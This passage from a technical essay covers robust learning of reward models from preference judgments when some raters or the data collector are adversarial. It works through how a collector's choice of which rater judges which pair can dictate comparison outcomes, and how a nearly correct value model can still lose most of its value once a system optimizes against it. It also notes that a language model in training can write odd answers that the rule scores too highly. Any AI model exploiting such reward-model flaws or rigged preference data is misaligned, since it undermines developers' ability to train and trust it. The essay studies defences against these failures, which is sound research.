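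Liu and colleagues also prove that the collector's control over the results can be complete. Applied to the three styles of medical answer, their theorem gives an example with 27 people, each with a consistent ranking. If all of them compared every pair, frank would beat cautious, cautious would beat brief, and frank would beat brief, each by 15 votes to 12. If each person compares only one pair, with nine people per pair, the collector can choose who judges which pair so that each of these winners either wins 7–2 or loses 3–6, in any combination, including a cycle. Control was less complete on real data from DICES, where honest judgments could produce the chosen set of results in 91 of 120 test problems.

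Every rater in these examples is genuine, so α is 1 and there is no impostor for a robust algorithm to remove. The best repair is to limit the collector's choice. In a second experiment, 48 people had rated the hazards in road videos, and the collector tried to push a model's scores either up or down. The two models' scores differed by 7.0 points on a 100-point scale. When a rule that ignored past judgments fixed half the assignments in advance, the difference fell to 2.8 points, with no loss of data.

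Requiring each person to judge a set number of items on each subject also helped with the videos, but showed no clear benefit for the chatbot conversations. Where practical, a developer can remove the collector's influence altogether by assigning every item at random.

### Acting on a nearly correct candidate

Suppose all these conditions hold and one candidate is within a distance $\rho$ of the supervisor's weights $w^*$, which have length 1. The candidate may predict most comparisons well and still lead a system to choose badly, because the system searches for the option with the highest score, and that search also finds options the candidate scores too highly.

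How much this matters depends on the available options. Suppose first that the system can choose any feature vector of length at most 1. It picks the one that points in the candidate's direction. If $\rho$ is less than 1, the sine of the angle between the candidate and $w^*$ is at most $\rho$, so the true value of the choice is at least

$$\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

of the best possible. For $\rho = 0.5$ this is 87%.

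Now suppose that each of $d$ features is a yes-or-no decision, $+1$ or $-1$, such as whether to include a warning. The supervisor gives every feature the same weight, $1/\sqrt d$. An error that moves one weight from $1/\sqrt d$ to just below zero adds only about $1/d$ to the squared distance, but it reverses the system's decision on that feature. A candidate at distance $\rho$ can therefore have the wrong sign on a share $\rho^2$ of the features. Each wrong decision turns a gain into an equal loss, so the true value falls to about

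$$1-2\rho^2$$

of the best possible. For $\rho = 0.5$, a quarter of the decisions are wrong and half the value is gone. With many features, the same candidate would still put about 83% of random pairs in the right order.

Unequal weights can be far worse. Suppose the supervisor gives one feature a weight of 0.9 and each of 4,095 minor features a weight of about 0.007. A candidate can have the wrong sign on every minor feature at a distance of only 0.44. The minor features together are worth about 31 times as much as the main one, so the system's choice is worth −94% of the best possible value.

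The error radius $\rho$ in the theory is often larger than 0.5. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that the unavoidable error often grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero. When estimating a mean with $\alpha = 0.1$, this error is about $1.5\sigma$ or $3.2\sigma$, ignoring constant factors, depending on the distribution of the genuine raters' views. If their spread $\sigma$ is as large as the length of the supervisor's weight vector, $\rho$ exceeds 1 in both cases, and the "nearly correct" candidate may point the opposite way. For $\rho$ to fall to 0.5, $\sigma$ must be at most a third or a sixth of that length, respectively.

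For comparisons, the table applies both formulas to the earlier method of averaging each rater's choices, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and the unknown constant $C$ again set to 1. The length of the supervisor's weight vector, $s$, determines how often raters make mistakes. The error is relative to a direction of length 1.

| Judgments per rater | Genuine raters | $\rho$ | Value kept, any direction | Value kept, yes-or-no decisions with equal weights |
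|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Never slip | 0.69 | 73% | 6% |
| 100 | $s = 2$ | 0.90 | 43% | −63% |
| 1,000 | Never slip | 0.22 | 98% | 91% |
| 1,000 | $s = 2$ | 0.29 | 96% | 84% |

These are worst cases. An ordinary error would rarely align this badly with the decisions, but an adversary who shapes the candidate could aim for that alignment. Reaching $\rho = 0.5$ takes about 190 judgments from each rater who never slips, or 330 if $s = 2$.

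A longer list would reduce the error, and Chen and colleagues show that few verified data would be enough to choose from it. Ignoring constants, about 85 verified reports of the supervisor's weights would be enough to find an entry within $0.5\sigma$ when $\alpha = 0.1$, compared with about 16,000 to estimate 4,096 weights from verified reports alone. However, the list would need over a billion entries, which is too many to build.

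Easier repairs change how the system uses the candidate value model. If the system can leave a feature at a neutral setting of zero, it should do so whenever the candidate's weight on that feature is too small to trust. In the example with equal weights and $\rho = 0.5$, this keeps 75% of the value instead of 50%. Developers use a penalty for a similar purpose when they keep a language model close to its starting point.

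The supervisor can also compare the options that the candidates score highest, instead of random pairs. With 20 candidates, the system finds the top-scoring option for each, and the supervisor can identify the best of these 20 with 19 error-free comparisons. That option is at least as good as the nearly correct candidate's top-scoring option, so the designer doesn't need to know which candidate is nearly correct.

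### From linear rules to neural networks

The theorems above cover means and linear rules, but a deployed reward model is usually a neural network whose internal features change during training. The proofs don't carry over to whole networks.

The general theorem of Charikar and colleagues requires convex losses, for which every local minimum is a global one, but a network's loss is not convex in its parameters. Distance between parameters also no longer reliably measures how differently two models score. Swapping two internal units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the scores. A single layer of ten units can be rearranged in over 3.6 million ways, so two raters with identical values could have networks whose parameters are far apart. An algorithm that clusters parameters could then fail to group those raters together.

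A developer can avoid both problems by freezing a trained network, using its last-layer activations as fixed features, and learning only the weights on those features. The loss is then convex, and a small change in the weights makes a small change in the scores. Averaging each rater's choices also works if the features have roughly the right distribution.

The theory assumes that the supervisor's values are linear in the network's features, but they may not be, even if the network is frozen. If two answers have the same features but the supervisor prefers one of them, every candidate scores them equally, and neither more candidates nor more verified judgments will help. The developer could test for this by fitting weights to part of a large set of trusted judgments and checking the errors on the rest, but the developer has few trusted judgments to begin with.

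The features may also not fit the assumptions of the proofs. They are rarely bell-shaped, and rescaling them removes correlations but doesn't make them bell-shaped. With thousands of features, the minimum number of raters for $\alpha = 0.1$ is about 41,000. Keeping only 50 combinations of features would cut this to 500, but would discard any value that depends on the rest. The developer must train the network and choose the combinations without using the untrusted judgments, because otherwise an adversary could influence what every candidate can express.

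A linear rule that was accurate on the raters' examples may also fail under optimization, because a language model in training can write unusual answers whose features resemble those of good ones. The developer can send samples of the new answers to the supervisor during training and stop when the rule's scores diverge from the verified judgments.

A compromise is to use the linear method only to sort raters into blocs, then train a full network on each bloc's judgments. The networks could capture values that the fixed features miss, but no theorem covers their training, so the developer would have to rely on tests. An and Du describe how tests of neural networks that run auctions can mislead. Designers train these networks so that bidders gain little by lying, and check them by searching for profitable lies. If the search is too weak, it misses lies that a better search would find, and the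 network passes the check.
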